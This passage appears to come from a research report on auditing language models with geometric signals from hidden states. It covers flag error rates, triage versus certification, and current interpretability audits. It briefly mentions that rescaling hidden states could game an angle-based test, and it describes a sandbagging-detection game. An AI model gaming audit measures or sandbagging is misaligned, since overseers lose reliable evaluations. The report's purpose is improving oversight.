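| Compositional interference | Hidden states | Correct answers for the validation set | One pass per component | Tests of about 10% of the combinations |
| Class-cluster dimension | Hidden states | The class of each image | One pass per image, 50 images per class | Networks of similar accuracy |
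| Description length | Permission to train the model | Examples with and without each feature | Repeated training | Results of earlier fine-tuning |
| Attention pattern | Attention weights | None | One pass for each of about 1,000 familiar inputs | Many models trained on the same task |
| Counterfactual simulation | Permission to edit hidden states | About 1,000 correctly answered questions | Several patched answers per question | A known mechanism and its location |
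| Model's confidence | Token probabilities | None | One answer | A threshold |
| Repeated sampling | Text only | None | Five answers per question | A threshold |

The offset and effective rank can be computed without running the model, but this saves little work. To score 1,000 tasks, the offset would need about 100,000 correct answers. An auditor who has those answers can also run the model on the questions, and each run needs only one pass to produce the first token of the answer. The same pass provides the hidden states for the logit lens, which Khandelwal and Pavlick used to determine the strategy that the offset is supposed to predict. The offset therefore saves a few passes per task and the work of listing the intermediate results. This saving matters only if the auditor would otherwise use a test that takes more compute, such as patching.

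Measuring interference can save more testing when there are many combinations to test. Effective rank gives only one score for the whole model, so it can't show which tasks are risky.

### A hypothetical audit of 1,000 tasks

Suppose an auditor has 1,000 tasks and the model solves 100 of them by a shortcut. A geometric signal flags 80% of the shortcut tasks (its sensitivity) and leaves 80% of the others unflagged (its specificity). These numbers are illustrative, because no published predictor of strategy has established error rates like these.

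| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| No shortcut | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Total | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |

The signal flags 260 tasks, and only 80 of the flags (31%) are right. Most are wrong because there are nine times as many tasks without a shortcut, so a 20% error rate among them produces more flags than an 80% success rate among the rest. If *p* is the share of tasks with a shortcut, the share of flags that are right is

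$$\frac{\text{sensitivity} \times p}{\text{sensitivity} \times p + (1-\text{specificity})(1-p)}$$

If only ten of the 1,000 tasks used a shortcut, the same signal would flag 206 tasks, but only eight of those (4%) would be ones that used one.

Even so, the signal could save a lot of work. An auditor who picked tasks at random would have to test about 800 of them to find 80 shortcuts. With the signal, 260 tests are enough. The signal is worth using if scoring all 1,000 tasks takes less work than running the 540 tests it saves.

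A weaker signal saves the auditor less work. If the scores of both groups follow normal curves with the same spread, 80% sensitivity and specificity correspond to an AUROC of about 0.88. The best internal signal for bracket models reached about that level with familiar training settings and 0.75 with unfamiliar ones. At 0.75, a balanced threshold would give a sensitivity and specificity of about 68%, and the auditor would have to check about 353 flags to find 68 shortcuts.

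This calculation leaves out the tracing needed to measure the signal's accuracy. To estimate its sensitivity, the auditor needs tasks that the model is known to solve with a shortcut. Tracing 100 randomly chosen tasks would find about ten. If the signal flagged eight of these, the 95% interval for its sensitivity would run from 44% to 97%. If it flagged 80 out of 100, the interval would narrow to between 71% and 87%. But finding 100 shortcut tasks would mean tracing all 1,000, and the auditor would then no longer need the signal.

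A signal is useful only if its error rates on tasks or models that someone has already traced also hold for untraced ones. For the constant offset, there are 12 traced tasks in Llama 3 3B and largely the same tasks in four other models.

### Triage and certification

In triage, the auditor uses a signal only to decide what to test first. A false alarm leads to one unnecessary test. A missed shortcut ends up at the end of the testing order, as it might have with random testing. A signal can therefore be useful even if most of its flags are wrong, as in the example.

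Certification means accepting the unflagged tasks without further tests. In the example, the auditor would approve 740 tasks and be wrong about 20 of them, or 2.7%. That is better than the 10% error rate from approving everything, but it may be far too high if a shortcut could cause serious harm. Lowering the threshold would miss fewer shortcuts but flag many more tasks. Under the same assumptions, catching 95% of the shortcuts would mean flagging about 530 of the 1,000 tasks, and the auditor would still miss five shortcuts.

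The missed cases may also have something in common. If a model can memorize a certain kind of answer without producing an offset, the signal will miss that kind every time, and a low average error rate will hide these misses. Repeating the measurement would not help, because the same weights always give the same score.

Certification also gives developers a reason to influence the score. Rescaling hidden states can change their angles without changing the output, so a developer might be able to use it to pass a test based on angles. Triage carries less of this risk if the auditor also tests some unflagged tasks at random. The auditor can also use those tests to estimate how many shortcuts the signal misses.

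### How auditors work now

None of the studies of geometric predictors discussed here describes a lab or outside evaluator using such a predictor in an audit. Audits that look inside models examine them while they run. In Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, as cheema describes it, an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a judge scores the evidence for various internal states from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or higher means the tools connected the state to a particular choice the model made. Such an audit can examine the behavior directly, but only after the model has produced it.

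In December 2025, AISI reported on an auditing game that tested ten methods for detecting sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. A similar game would be a good test of geometric predictors. One team could train models to solve some tasks by shortcuts and others in steps, and a second team, which had never seen the models, could try to identify the shortcuts from geometry alone. This would measure the error rates that auditors need to know.

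So far, the evidence comes mostly from models far smaller than the ones auditors care most about. Khandelwal and Pavlick measured offsets in models with up to 13 billion parameters, and Lu and colleagues measured interference in models with up to 14 billion. Ye and colleagues measured cohesion in models with up to 1.5 billion, and Kulkarni and colleagues measured effective rank in models with up to 75 million. A few related measurements, including the straightness of paths through representation space and the regressions that predicted harmful answers after fine-tuning, used models with 27 to 32 billion parameters.
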